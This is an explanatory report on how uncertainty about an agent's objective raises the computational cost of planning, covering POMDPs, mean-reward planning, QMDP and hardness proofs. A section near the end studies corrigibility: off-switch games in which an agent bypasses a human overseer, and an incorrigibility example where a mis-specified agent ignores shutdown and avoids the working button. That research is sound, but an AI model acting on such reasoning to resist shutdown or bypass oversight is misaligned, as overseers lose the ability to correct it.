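# The computational cost of planning when an agent is uncertain about its own objective

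## Planning with a known objective and with an unknown one

In artificial intelligence and operations research, planning means computing what to do now in view of what may happen later. The standard theory assumes that the objective is known. A designer writes down a reward function, which assigns a number to what the agent does and where it ends up, and the planner looks for behaviour that collects the most reward on average. But often nobody can write that function down with confidence. A household robot may not know which meal its owner wants, and a person ordering software may be unable to list every property it should have.

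One way to handle an unknown objective is to give the agent a set Θ of candidate objectives and a probability for each. The reward parameter θ specifies which candidate is the true one. The agent's belief is its current probability distribution over θ. The agent plans with the whole belief, which includes planning how to learn more. The mathematics for this is decades old, but exact planning with a belief usually takes far more computation than planning for one fixed objective.

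### When the agent knows the objective

The usual model of planning with a known objective is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set X of states, a set A of actions, a transition probability T(x, a, x′) that action a in state x leads to state x′, a reward r(x, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. The agent sees the current state before it acts. Since the next state depends only on the current state and action, the agent gains nothing by remembering how it got there, so a policy only needs to assign an action to each state.

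Let V(x) be the highest expected total reward that the agent can collect from state x onward. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(x) = max over a of { r(x, a) + γ Σ T(x, a, x′) V(x′) }, where the sum is over all next states x′.

The value of a state is thus the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of wherever that action leads. If the agent will act for a fixed number of steps, the planner starts at the last step and works backwards, at a cost of roughly |X|² × |A| operations per step. If there is no last step, V appears on both sides of the equation, and linear programming (minimizing a linear function under linear inequalities) can find it. The program has one unknown per state and one inequality per pair of state and action. Algorithms that solve linear programs in polynomial time have existed since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, and in November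 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial one, whose number of arithmetic steps does not grow with the length of the numbers in the problem, as Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

Polynomial here means polynomial in the number of states, which can be enormous. A grid of 1,100 cells, each holding one of ten kinds of block, has 10¹¹⁰⁰ configurations. Planning for a known objective can therefore also take a great deal of computation. This report examines the computation that uncertainty about the objective adds.

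### When it does not

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a small kitchen problem that serves well as an illustration. A person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or a tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). In each round the person and a robot each add one unit of some ingredient, or nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if the desired meal comes out and 0 otherwise. The robot does not know which meal the person wants, and the person cannot tell it directly. In the simplest version the person follows a fixed rule that depends only on the desired meal and the ingredients already prepared. (A person who also plans around what the robot will learn turns the problem into an assistance game, which needs separate treatment.)

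The robot learns from what the person does. To do so it needs a human model, P(h | x, θ), the assumed probability of each human action h given the situation and the objective. After it sees h, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(θ) = b(θ) P(h | x, θ) / Σ b(θ′) P(h | x, θ′), with the sum over all θ′ in Θ.

Suppose the robot initially assigns probability 1/2 each to the person wanting soup and wanting a sandwich. A person who wants soup adds tomatoes first half of the time, while a person who wants a sandwich does so by mistake one time in ten. If the person adds tomatoes first, the probability of soup rises from 1/2 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 5/6. If both kinds of person add meat first equally often, seeing meat first leaves the probability at 1/2.

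The robot now faces a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The full state is the pair (x, θ). The robot sees x, the ingredients on the counter, but not θ, which never changes, and the person's actions serve as its observations. A policy can no longer assign an action to each full state, because the robot cannot tell which one it is in. What it does must depend on the history of observations or, equivalently, on the belief, which keeps everything in that history that matters for the future. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, describe the standard conversion: every POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are the beliefs that the agent could reach. The Bellman equation then becomes

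V(x, b) = max over a of { Σ b(θ) r(x, a; θ) + γ Σ P(z | x, b, a) V(x′, b′) }.

The first sum is the immediate reward averaged over the belief. The second sum is over every observation z the robot might make next. Each z consists of the person's action and the resulting state x′, which together produce the updated belief b′.

This equation has the same form as the earlier one, but it is harder to solve because V now depends on the agent's belief as well as the state of the world. With two possible meals, a belief is a single number between 0 and 1. With three it is a point in a triangle, and with n it is a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions. That space is continuous, so a table cannot list every belief. Rounding the probabilities makes the list finite, but it soon becomes too long. With ten possible objectives and probabilities in whole percentages, there are about 4.3 trillion beliefs for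 every state of the world.

### Conditional plans and α-vectors

When the number of steps is finite, the planner can handle the continuous space of beliefs exactly by listing complete courses of action and finding the beliefs at which each one is best. Each course of action is a conditional plan σ, which consists of an action to take now and, for each possible observation, a further conditional plan to follow afterwards. In the kitchen, one such plan is to prepare meat now, then copy the person if they add bread or tomatoes and do nothing if they add meat.

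Each plan has a definite value in each full state. If σ starts with action a and continues with plan v(z) after observation z, that value is

α(σ; x, θ) = r(x, a; θ) + γ Σ P(x′, z | x, θ, a) α(v(z); x′, θ), with the sum over x′ and z.

The list of these values across all full states is the plan's α-vector. The agent does not know θ, so it values the plan at the average Σ b(θ) α(σ; x, θ), which is a linear function of the belief b. The best achievable value at any belief is the largest such average over all plans.

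A made-up example with three plans shows the shape of the optimal value function. A robot doesn't know whether a person wants a sandwich or soup. Making a sandwich at once is worth 1 if the person wants a sandwich and 0 if they want soup, and making soup at once is worth the reverse. Waiting for a clue before cooking is worth 0.8 either way because of the delay. Plotted against the probability that the person wants soup, the values of these plans are three straight lines. Waiting is best between 0.2 and 0.8. Below that range the robot should make a sandwich at once, and above it the robot should make soup at once. The optimal value function is the upper edge of the three lines, so it is piecewise linear and convex, and a finite set of vectors, one per line, describes it for infinitely many beliefs.

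The set can be very large, though. A plan for T steps must specify an action for every sequence of observations that could arise along the way. If A is the set of actions and Z is the set of possible observations, there are 1 + |Z| + |Z|² + … + |Z|ᵀ⁻¹ such sequences, and the number of plans is |A| raised to the power of that sum. In the kitchen, the robot has four actions and can observe four human actions. The table compares the number of plans with the number of state–action pairs that a planner must evaluate if it knows the meal, and with the number of action evaluations in a plain forward search from one starting belief.

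| Rounds | Meal known: state–action pairs | Meal unknown: evaluations in a forward search | Meal unknown: conditional plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 44 | 68 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 184 | 1,092 | about 4.4 × 10¹² |
| 4 | 520 | 17,476 | about 1.5 × 10⁵¹ |
| 10 | 16,060 | about 2.9 × 10¹¹ | about 10²¹⁰⁴³⁵ |

The forward search takes much less computation than listing plans because the robot can choose the best continuation after each observation independently of the other branches. Its computation still multiplies by 16 with every round, whereas the computation for a known meal grows polynomially. Practical solvers need less computation than either column on the right because they merge histories that lead to the same belief and discard plans that are not the best at any belief. The size of the reduction depends on the problem.

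### Measuring difficulty

Even if one method is slow, a faster one may exist. To make claims about every possible method, complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources that a solution requires. They work with yes-or-no questions, so for planning they ask whether there is a policy whose expected reward is at least K. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering this question.

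P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the input. NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One such problem is deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Finding such an assignment may be hard, but checking one is easy. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP is defined like NP, but with exponential time in place of polynomial time. Each class contains the ones before it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

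Bernstein and colleagues point out that P and NEXP are known to differ, so a NEXP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. The same conclusion for NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems depends on the unproved conjectures P ≠ NP and P ≠ PSPACE. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, as Aaronson (2026) relates in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

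Some older statements about "exponential time" now need care, because in October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. This was the conjecture that 3-SAT (a standard NP-complete version of the formula problem) needs time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the refutation does not extend to all of NP. The best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, for instance, still take roughly 2ⁿ time for n cities. The new algorithm also makes nothing faster in practice, since Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. It is safest to read "PSPACE-complete" as meaning that nobody expects a polynomial-time algorithm.

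### What is proved about POMDPs

The central result comes from *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987), which showed that planning in an MDP is P-complete, and that planning with partially observed states is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is finite and short relative to the rest of the problem description.

Polynomial memory is enough because the forward search can explore one branch at a time, store only that branch and the running totals, and then reuse the space. The lower bound comes from encoding logical formulas with alternating quantifiers as planning problems. Such a formula has the form "there is a value for the first variable such that, for every value of the second, there is a value for the third", and so on. The agent's choices represent "there is" and chance outcomes represent "for every", so a policy reaches the target reward only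 if it has a good response to every possible chance outcome.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that an optimal policy most likely has no efficient implementation at the moment of use, even after unlimited precomputation. So although amortization (training a network once so that it can answer later with little computation) may work very well on particular problems, one should not expect it to be exactly optimal on all of them.

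Some restrictions on what the agent sees make the problem easier. If the agent receives no observations, the problem is NP-complete, since a plan is then just a list of actions. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) proved that it is also NP-complete when the agent sees either the true state or nothing at each step. But if the agent gets partial clues whenever the state is hidden, as it does about θ from a human's behaviour, the problem remains PSPACE-hard, even when every state has a positive chance of being revealed at each step.

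Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that the policy question for infinite-horizon POMDPs is undecidable, with or without discounting. No algorithm answers it correctly in every case, however long it runs. With discounting, though, only the exact comparison with a threshold is undecidable. Distant rewards hardly matter, so a planner can cut the problem off and accept a small error. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step 149 is worth less than 0.01 in total. But a search 149 steps deep with the kitchen's branching would still involve more than 10¹⁷⁸ evaluations.

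Settling for a good policy instead of the best one does not generally make planning efficient. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, no polynomial-time algorithm for several variants of the problem can guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the optimum. This result is unconditional for some variants, and for others it assumes that certain complexity classes are distinct, as most theorists believe.

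When an agent is uncertain only about its objective, the upper bound still applies, because the problem with state (x, θ) is a POMDP. The lower bound does not carry over, because the agent sees the world perfectly and the one hidden quantity never changes, so its uncertainty is much more limited than the general theorems allow. Separate work on hidden-goal problems established how hard this case is. If the human is a second planner with private information, the natural general model is the Dec-POMDP, in which several cooperating agents each see different things. Bernstein and colleagues proved that problem NEXP-complete for two agents, again with a short horizon.

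### Three separate costs

According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex settings because deciding under reward uncertainty is hard and because the approach needs an accurate model of the human. Uncertainty about the objective increases the computation needed for planning in three ways, and a method that reduces one may not reduce the others.

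Computing the belief with Bayes' rule takes one multiplication per candidate objective and then a sum. This is trivial when the candidates are two meals. But Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft game in which an assistant helps a person construct a house the assistant has never seen. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and no computer can store a separate probability for each.

**Planning with the belief.** Even if the agent were given the exact belief after every observation, it would still have to look ahead through the observations it might receive and the beliefs that would follow. The table above counts only the computation for this lookahead. Updating the belief takes almost no computation in any row, because there are only two candidate meals.

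An agent uncertain about its objective needs data that informs its belief. If the person in the kitchen starts with meat, the robot's belief stays at even odds, and no amount of computation will change that. The robot has to wait for a more informative action or do something to prompt one. This uses up rounds and human effort rather than processor time, and sometimes leads to mistakes. Fitting the human model also takes data.

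If the agent replaces its belief with a point estimate, a single best-guess reward function, the planning problem becomes an ordinary MDP again and takes much less computation to solve. The agent must still process the evidence to arrive at a good guess. However, it no longer has a reason to seek more evidence, because a planner that treats its objective as known assigns no value to learning about it.

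## When averaging over objectives is enough, and when it is not

If an agent will receive no more evidence about θ whatever it does, it loses nothing by ignoring the value of learning. It can replace its belief with the average of the candidate reward functions, solve one ordinary MDP, and do exactly as well as an agent that plans with the whole belief.

### Why the average is enough without learning

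The result needs two conditions. The agent must learn nothing more about θ, and θ must affect only rewards, so that the transition probabilities are the same under every candidate. Take any policy π. Since nothing the agent sees or causes depends on θ, π produces the same distribution of states and actions whichever candidate is true. Its expected total reward is therefore

Σ b(θ) E[ Σ γᵗ r(xₜ, aₜ; θ) ] = E[ Σ γᵗ r̄(xₜ, aₜ) ], where r̄(x, a) = Σ b(θ) r(x, a; θ).

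The sums with b(θ) run over the candidates, and the other sums run over time steps. Expectation is linear, so adding up the rewards and then averaging over θ gives the same number as averaging over θ first. The right-hand side is the value of π in an MDP with reward r̄. The equality holds for every policy, so the best policy for r̄ is also best for the uncertain agent.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for an agent that has inferred a belief from an expert's behaviour. They wrote the reward function as a vector R with one entry per state, so the value of a policy is (I − γTπ)⁻¹R, where Tπ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy. This value is linear in R. They stated their theorem for every p-norm of the shortfall across states, but linearity proves it only for p = 1, where the shortfalls of the separate states are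 added together. Under other norms, a different policy can score better because its shortfalls in different states occur under the same θ.

Uncertainty then adds almost no computation to planning. The planner makes one pass over the candidates to compute r̄ and solves one MDP. If there are too many candidates to sum over, it can estimate r̄ from samples, and that computation is part of inference.

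The condition that θ affects only rewards is easy to overlook. Suppose the robot in the kitchen can phone a caterer who already knows the order. The caterer brings whichever meal the person wants, soup or a sandwich, so the call is always worth 1. But if the robot considers the person equally likely to want either meal, each has an average reward of 1/2. A planner that uses these averages values the call at only 1/2, because averaging discards the correlation between what the person wants and what arrives.

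### Guessing, averaging and asking

A small example shows what an agent loses by averaging over objectives when it could learn which one is correct. The agent gives θ1 probability 0.6 and θ2 probability 0.4. Action a1 has reward 10 under θ1 and −10 under θ2, a2 has reward −10 under θ1 and 10 under θ2, and a safe action has reward 3 under both. Each of these three actions ends the problem. Before choosing one, the agent can ask a person, who reveals θ, but asking reduces its total reward by 1. There is no discounting for now.

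| What the agent does | Reward if θ1 is true | Reward if θ2 is true | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 (best for the most probable objective) | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| a2 | −10 | 10 | −2 |
| Safe action (best for the average objective) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ask, then take the better action | 9 | 9 | 9 |

An agent that plans for the most probable objective takes a1, expecting a reward of 10 but earning 2 on average. An agent that uses mean-reward planning, which treats the average reward function as the true one, takes the safe action and earns 3. An agent that commits to one candidate objective never takes the safe action, however evenly its belief is split, because that action is not the best one under either candidate.

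The most probable objective also depends on how the designer divides the candidates. If the designer splits θ1 into two nearly identical versions with probability 0.3 each, θ2 becomes the most probable candidate. The agent then switches to a2 and earns −2, although its information has not changed. The split does not affect the average. Ramachandran and Amir also prefer the mean for beliefs with several peaks, which they consider typical when an agent infers rewards from behaviour.

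Philosophers face the same choice when they ask how a person should act while unsure which moral theory is true. One answer, known as My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory in which the person has the most credence. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that in some sequences of choices, this rule does worse in expected moral value than the opposite choices would, according to every theory in which the person has any credence. However, the rule avoids having to compare amounts of value between theories, which averaging requires. If someone multiplied all of θ2's rewards by ten, the best action under each candidate would stay the same, but a2 would then have the highest average, 34. Mean-reward planning therefore makes sense only when the candidate reward functions share a scale.

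Asking yields 9, far more than either guess. Before subtracting the penalty for asking, the value of information is 10 − 3 = 7, which is the reward the agent would get if it knew θ minus the most it can expect without knowing. It should ask if the penalty is below 7. More generally, if the agent gives θ1 probability p, the value of information is 10 − max(|20p − 10|, 3). This stays at 7 while p is between 0.35 and 0.65 and falls to zero at certainty. With a penalty of 1, the agent should ask whenever p is between 0.05 and 0.95.

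Neither of the point-estimate planners asks a question. The mean-reward planner expects to take the safe action whatever the answer, so it calculates that asking would only lower its expected reward from 3 to 2. The planner that has settled on θ1 calculates that asking would lower its expected reward from 10 to 9. Recomputing the average after every observation does not fix this. Reinforcement learning researchers call that approach the mean MDP, and *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) describes it as holding the belief fixed during planning. Such an agent uses evidence it happens to receive, but sees no reason to give up reward to obtain any.

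In longer problems, a single action can earn reward, reveal information and change the world at once. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes optimal behaviour in a POMDP as a more complicated value-of-information calculation that weighs all three effects. A planner performs this calculation by searching over future beliefs.

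### QMDP and the free wait

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, proposed a compromise called QMDP. The planner first solves a separate MDP for each candidate objective θ to find Q(x, a; θ), the value of taking action a in state x and then acting optimally with full knowledge of θ. The agent then chooses the action with the largest average value, Σ b(θ) Q(x, a; θ). This amounts to assuming that all uncertainty about θ will disappear after the next action. QMDP requires solving |Θ| ordinary planning problems, with no search over beliefs.

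In the example above, QMDP gives the right answer. It values the safe action at 3 and asking at −1 + 10 = 9, so the agent asks. But suppose the agent can also wait, for a reward of 0. QMDP values waiting at 10, because it assumes that the agent will know θ one step later whatever it does now. The agent waits, learns nothing, and makes the same choice at every later step. It earns 0, less than it would have earned by guessing.

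*Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) notes that QMDP takes information-gathering actions in some problems but not in others, correcting the common overstatement that it never does. In the example, whether QMDP asks depends on whether waiting has a smaller penalty than asking, because it compares the two penalties without accounting for the information that only asking provides. For an assistant that can stand by while a person works, waiting often has almost no penalty.

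Searching a few steps ahead before applying QMDP can correct the mistake. Let γ = 0.95, so that asking and then acting is worth −1 + 9.5 = 8.5. An agent that searches one or two steps ahead with correct belief updates, and applies QMDP's values at the end of the search, still prefers to wait. With two steps, the total for waiting each time and then using QMDP's optimistic estimate is 8.57. With three steps, that total drops to 8.15, so the agent asks. However, each extra step of search multiplies the computation when a problem has many actions and observations.

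QMDP's value is never lower than the true optimum, since an agent cannot do worse by having more information. More careful planners can therefore discard any option whose QMDP value is below that of a plan they have already found. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* reports a test on a maze of only 20 rooms, which the exact solvers tried on it could not solve. Choosing actions directly from QMDP's values was the fastest of the methods based on full observability, but a one-step search tended to give better control.

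### When the answer arrives anyway

An agent can also learn without taking any action to get information. Suppose it has no way to ask, but the person will announce θ tomorrow whatever happens. Waiting is now the right choice, because it is worth 10 and taking the safe action today is worth only 3. Mean-reward planning still undervalues waiting, because under the fixed average reward function the best action tomorrow is also worth 3.

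*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) calls this kind of problem a delayed specification assistance game. The agent learns nothing about the reward function until the human reveals all of it, at a random time that does not depend on the agent's actions. In one of the paper's examples, a restaurant's staff do not know what their first customer will order, so they prepare in a way that lets them cook many different dishes.

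Turner and colleagues proved that the best behaviour before the announcement trades off the average reward collected in the meantime against the average, over the candidates, of how well the agent could do from its current position once it knew the truth. Mean-reward planning gets the second quantity wrong because it looks for the single policy with the highest average value, max over π of Σ b(θ) Vπ(x; θ). An agent that will be told θ can choose a separate policy for each candidate and obtain Σ b(θ) max over π of Vπ(x; θ). The average of the maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the average. The difference is what the agent gains by being able to choose its policy after learning θ, which makes irreversible actions less attractive.

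This problem is nevertheless cheap to solve in an important case. If the human makes the announcement with a fixed probability p at each step, Turner and colleagues showed that the agent should behave as if it were in an ordinary MDP with discount factor (1 − p)γ and reward

R′(x) = (1 − p) Σ b(θ) r(x; θ) + p Σ b(θ) V(x; θ),

where V(x; θ) is the optimal value of state x when θ is known. With a finite set of candidates, a planner can solve one MDP for each and then one more. There is no explosion of possible beliefs because the agent only ever has its original belief or certainty.

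In the running example with γ = 0.95, waiting beats the safe action when p is above about 2.3 percent, or an average wait of less than about 44 steps. As the expected delay grows without limit, the problem reduces to maximizing the average reward.

The assumption that the announcement comes regardless of the agent's actions matters a lot. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that tries to keep its options open might prevent people who share its environment from correcting it.

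### Letting a person switch the agent off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that decides whether a person can correct it. The paper starts from the same averaging result and points out that the result assumes the agent will learn nothing more about its objective. This assumption fails when a person's use of an off switch carries information about the objective.

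In their game a robot has in mind an action whose value to the person is U. The person knows U and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and let the person decide. A rational person allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if it is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without deferring, the robot can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off. The value of deferring over the better of these is

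Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Let G = E[max(U, 0)] be the expected gain from cases where the action is good, and L = E[max(−U, 0)] the expected loss from cases where it is bad. Then E[U] = G − L. If G is larger, Δ = G − (G − L) = L, and if L is larger, Δ = G, so Δ is the smaller of G and L and is never negative. For action a1 in the running example, G = 6 and L = 4, so deferring is worth 6, acting at once is worth 2, and Δ is 4.

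A mean-reward planner would bypass the person here. It uses the correct probability, 0.6, that the person will allow a1, but it values a1 at its average of 2 whether or not the person allows it. It therefore values deferring at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 it expects from acting at once. This is the same kind of mistake that undervalued the caterer, because the calculation omits the fact that the person allows a1 exactly when it is good.

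The value of deferring falls to zero when G or L is zero, that is, when the robot is certain whether the action is good or bad. The robot may still be very unsure how good or bad the action is. For example, a robot that thinks an action is worth either 5 or 50 gains nothing by asking permission.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the person gives the wrong response to a1 with probability e. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting at once only if e is below 0.4. With symmetric payoffs like these, the robot defers exactly when the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot's own best guess. A robot certain of its objective never strictly prefers to defer, and any chance of human error makes it prefer to bypass the person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that when the human is only boundedly rational, the robot will leave its off switch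 alone only if it is uncertain.

For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the general trade-off

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is worth more when the robot's belief is wide and the person distinguishes well between good and bad actions. In the paper's simulations, though, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian belief, so a designer cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from.

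Several later works question how far the result carries over to real agents. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an agent might not defer: it might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer. An agent that plans with the mean reward is a simple example of one that does not value learning.

Another objection is that the agent may have a better way to learn. In the running example, deferring earns 6, because a veto leaves the agent with nothing to do, while asking and then acting earns 9. An agent with that option would rather bypass the off switch, find out θ and act on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists it with overconfident agents and irrational humans among the conditions that weaken the result. *Updated deference* takes the objection to its limit,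 where an agent has learned everything it can from people and has no further reason to defer to them. An agent that foresees this may resist shutdown now in order to act on what it will know later. Uncertainty that no observation could resolve does not help either, because by the mean-reward theorem the agent averages over it and behaves as if it had one fixed objective.

An agent's refusal to defer does no harm if it has learned the right objective, but Δ depends on the agent's own belief, which may be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a risky action is actually worth 2 or −50, depending on θ, but one time in ten a programmer's sign error makes the agent value it at 2 or 54. Both faulty values are positive, so the agent sees no benefit in deferring, however much it learns about θ, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. It therefore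 loses 50 in 5 percent of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no game can earn more than 2, the expected result is negative. Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown instruction raises the achievable average to 0.9, but the expected result is negative again if the faulty agent can avoid the state where the shutdown button works.

One reader, commenting on *Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment*, writes that uncertainty about the objective does not by itself keep an agent correctable once it has taken in all the evidence, so somebody still has to specify a learning procedure that arrives at the right answer. The reader adds that researchers who doubt anyone can do this had hoped correctability would make it unnecessary. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead proposes ranking deference and the preservation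 of the off switch strictly above the agent's task, so that deference no longer depends on how uncertain the agent is. It also proves that an agent can be correctable without being beneficial, and beneficial without being correctable.

### What a small error in the reward costs

A point estimate can be good enough when it is close to the truth. Suppose an agent plans with an estimate r̂ that differs from the true reward r by at most ε for every state and action. Under any fixed policy, the two reward functions then give total values that differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ). Let π* be the best policy for r and π̂ the best policy for r̂. Then

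value of π* under r ≤ value of π* under r̂ + ε/(1 − γ)
≤ value of π̂ under r̂ + ε/(1 − γ)
≤ value of π̂ under r + 2ε/(1 − γ).

The middle step holds because π̂ is the best policy for r̂. So the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) by planning with the estimate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, an agent whose estimate is off by at most 0.01 loses at most 0.4 out of a possible total of 20. The bound cannot be improved in general, because if the estimate makes two actions look equal when one is better by 2ε at every step, the agent may choose the worse one forever.

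The bound also limits the value of information. If every candidate reward lies within ε of r̂ and θ affects only rewards, even an agent that knew θ would earn at most 2ε/(1 − γ) more than one that planned with r̂. A designer can then plan with r̂ instead of the belief and know the largest possible loss.

But the condition is demanding, and the bound is no help when candidate objectives disagree as much as they do in the running example. There, the average reward of a1 is 2, while its true reward under θ2 is −10. The error is 12, so the bound for this one-step choice is 24, which is more than the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes.

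A small average error does not satisfy the condition either. Suppose an estimate is correct except in one state out of a million, where it gives a reward of 1 instead of 0. Its average error is one in a million, but an agent that can reach that state and stay there may do so and earn nothing. A learned reward model with a low error on test examples may likewise have a large error somewhere the agent can reach. A large error can also be harmless. Adding 100 to the reward of every state and action makes ε equal to 100 but leaves the best policy unchanged, if the agent's actions do not affect how long the problem lasts.

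### Quadratic costs and certainty equivalence

In some problems, acting on a point estimate is optimal even though the agent keeps learning. A well-known example is linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, plus random noise, and the cost function is quadratic. Under the standard assumptions, the optimal controller estimates the hidden quantities and then acts as if the estimates were exact. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence.

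A two-step example shows why it works. An agent at position x wants to reach an unknown target θ, about which its belief has mean m and variance v. It moves by u₁ and then by u₂, and pays u₁² + u₂² plus the squared distance from the target at the end. Suppose it finds out θ after the first move. The best second move covers half of the remaining distance, which leaves a cost of (θ − x − u₁)²/2. Averaged over the belief, this is

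(m − x − u₁)²/2 + v/2.

The uncertainty adds v/2 to the cost regardless of u₁, so the agent should choose the same first move as if it knew that the target was at m. If it never finds out θ, the uncertainty adds v instead, and the best first move is still the same. Learning θ therefore reduces the cost by v/2, but the agent gains nothing by changing its first move in anticipation of learning it.

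In the ask-or-act example, by contrast, information about θ makes the agent switch between actions with sharply different payoffs, and a plan made for the average objective does not allow for the switch. Certainty equivalence also fails in linear-quadratic problems if the agent does not know how strongly its controls affect the state, because it may then learn more from a larger movement. If the agent could buy the target's location before its second move, it should pay any price below v/2, but an agent that treats m as the exact target would pay nothing.

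## How hard the problem is in the worst case

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) proved in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* that planning is hard in the worst case even when an agent is uncertain only about its objective. The hardness proofs for general POMDPs do not establish this.

### The hidden-goal proof

Their model is the hidden-goal MDP. At the start of each episode, a person draws a goal from a known distribution and keeps it until the end. The person and an assistant then take turns acting. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. The person follows a fixed rule that gives the probability of each action in each state under each goal. The rule need not be sensible. Rewards and transitions may depend on the goal. If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP.

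Fern and colleagues asked whether the assistant has a policy that earns at least a given expected reward within a short horizon. They proved that this question is PSPACE-complete even if no transition is random, a result that Fern and Tadepalli had first published in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. The upper bound carries over from POMDPs. For the lower bound they too translated quantified formulas into planning problems. The formulas have the form

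∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … ∃xₙ (C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₘ).

Each clause C lists conditions such as "x₁ is true" or "x₃ is false", and it holds if at least one of them does. The translation works like this:

- Every clause is a possible goal, and the person picks one at random with equal probabilities.
- The state records which variable comes next and a single bit v, which is 1 if the variables set so far already make the person's clause true.
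- The person sets the "for every" variables by tossing a fair coin, and the assistant sets the "there is" variables.
- After the last variable, the reward is 1 if v is 1, and 0 otherwise.

If the formula is true, the assistant can respond to the coin tosses so that every clause ends up true, and it earns 1 whatever the goal is. If the formula is false, some sequence of tosses leaves a clause false whatever the assistant does, and that clause may be the goal, so the expected reward is below 1. Anyone who could tell whether an expected reward of 1 is achievable could therefore tell whether the formula is true.

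The assistant can see v, but v changes only once the person's clause has become true, and by then the reward is secure. While v is 0, the assistant has to keep working on every clause that is still false.

Suppose a formula has two clauses, "at least one of x₁ and x₂ is true" and "at least one of x₁ and x₂ is false". If the person sets x₁ first, the assistant sets x₂ to the opposite value and always earns 1. If the assistant has to go first, its choice satisfies one clause, and the coin flip that sets x₁ satisfies the other with probability 1/2, so the assistant earns 3/4 on average.

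For general POMDPs, deterministic dynamics lower the complexity of planning from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete. They do not lower it here, because the person's coin tosses still introduce randomness.

It is unclear how far this result applies to real assistants. Fern and colleagues call the constructed problems "quite pathological", because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the knowledge. The proof also applies to planners that must be exactly right. With 50 clauses and 20 coin tosses, such a planner must distinguish a true formula, which has value 1, from a false one, which can have a value of about 0.99999998. The pathological cases led Fern and colleagues to define helper-action MDPs, a restricted class with better guarantees.

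### When only the reward depends on the objective

The hidden-goal result is consistent with the mean-reward theorem, even though planning is hard in the construction and the assistant learns nothing useful. The theorem also requires that θ not affect the transitions. In the construction it does, because setting x₂ to true changes the bit v under one goal but not under another.

One could rewrite the problem so that the goal affects only the final reward. The state would then have to record the value of every variable set so far, since any clause might be the one that determines the reward. Averaging would apply, but the MDP would be exponentially large. With 30 variables, the number of states would grow from 62 to about 2.1 billion.

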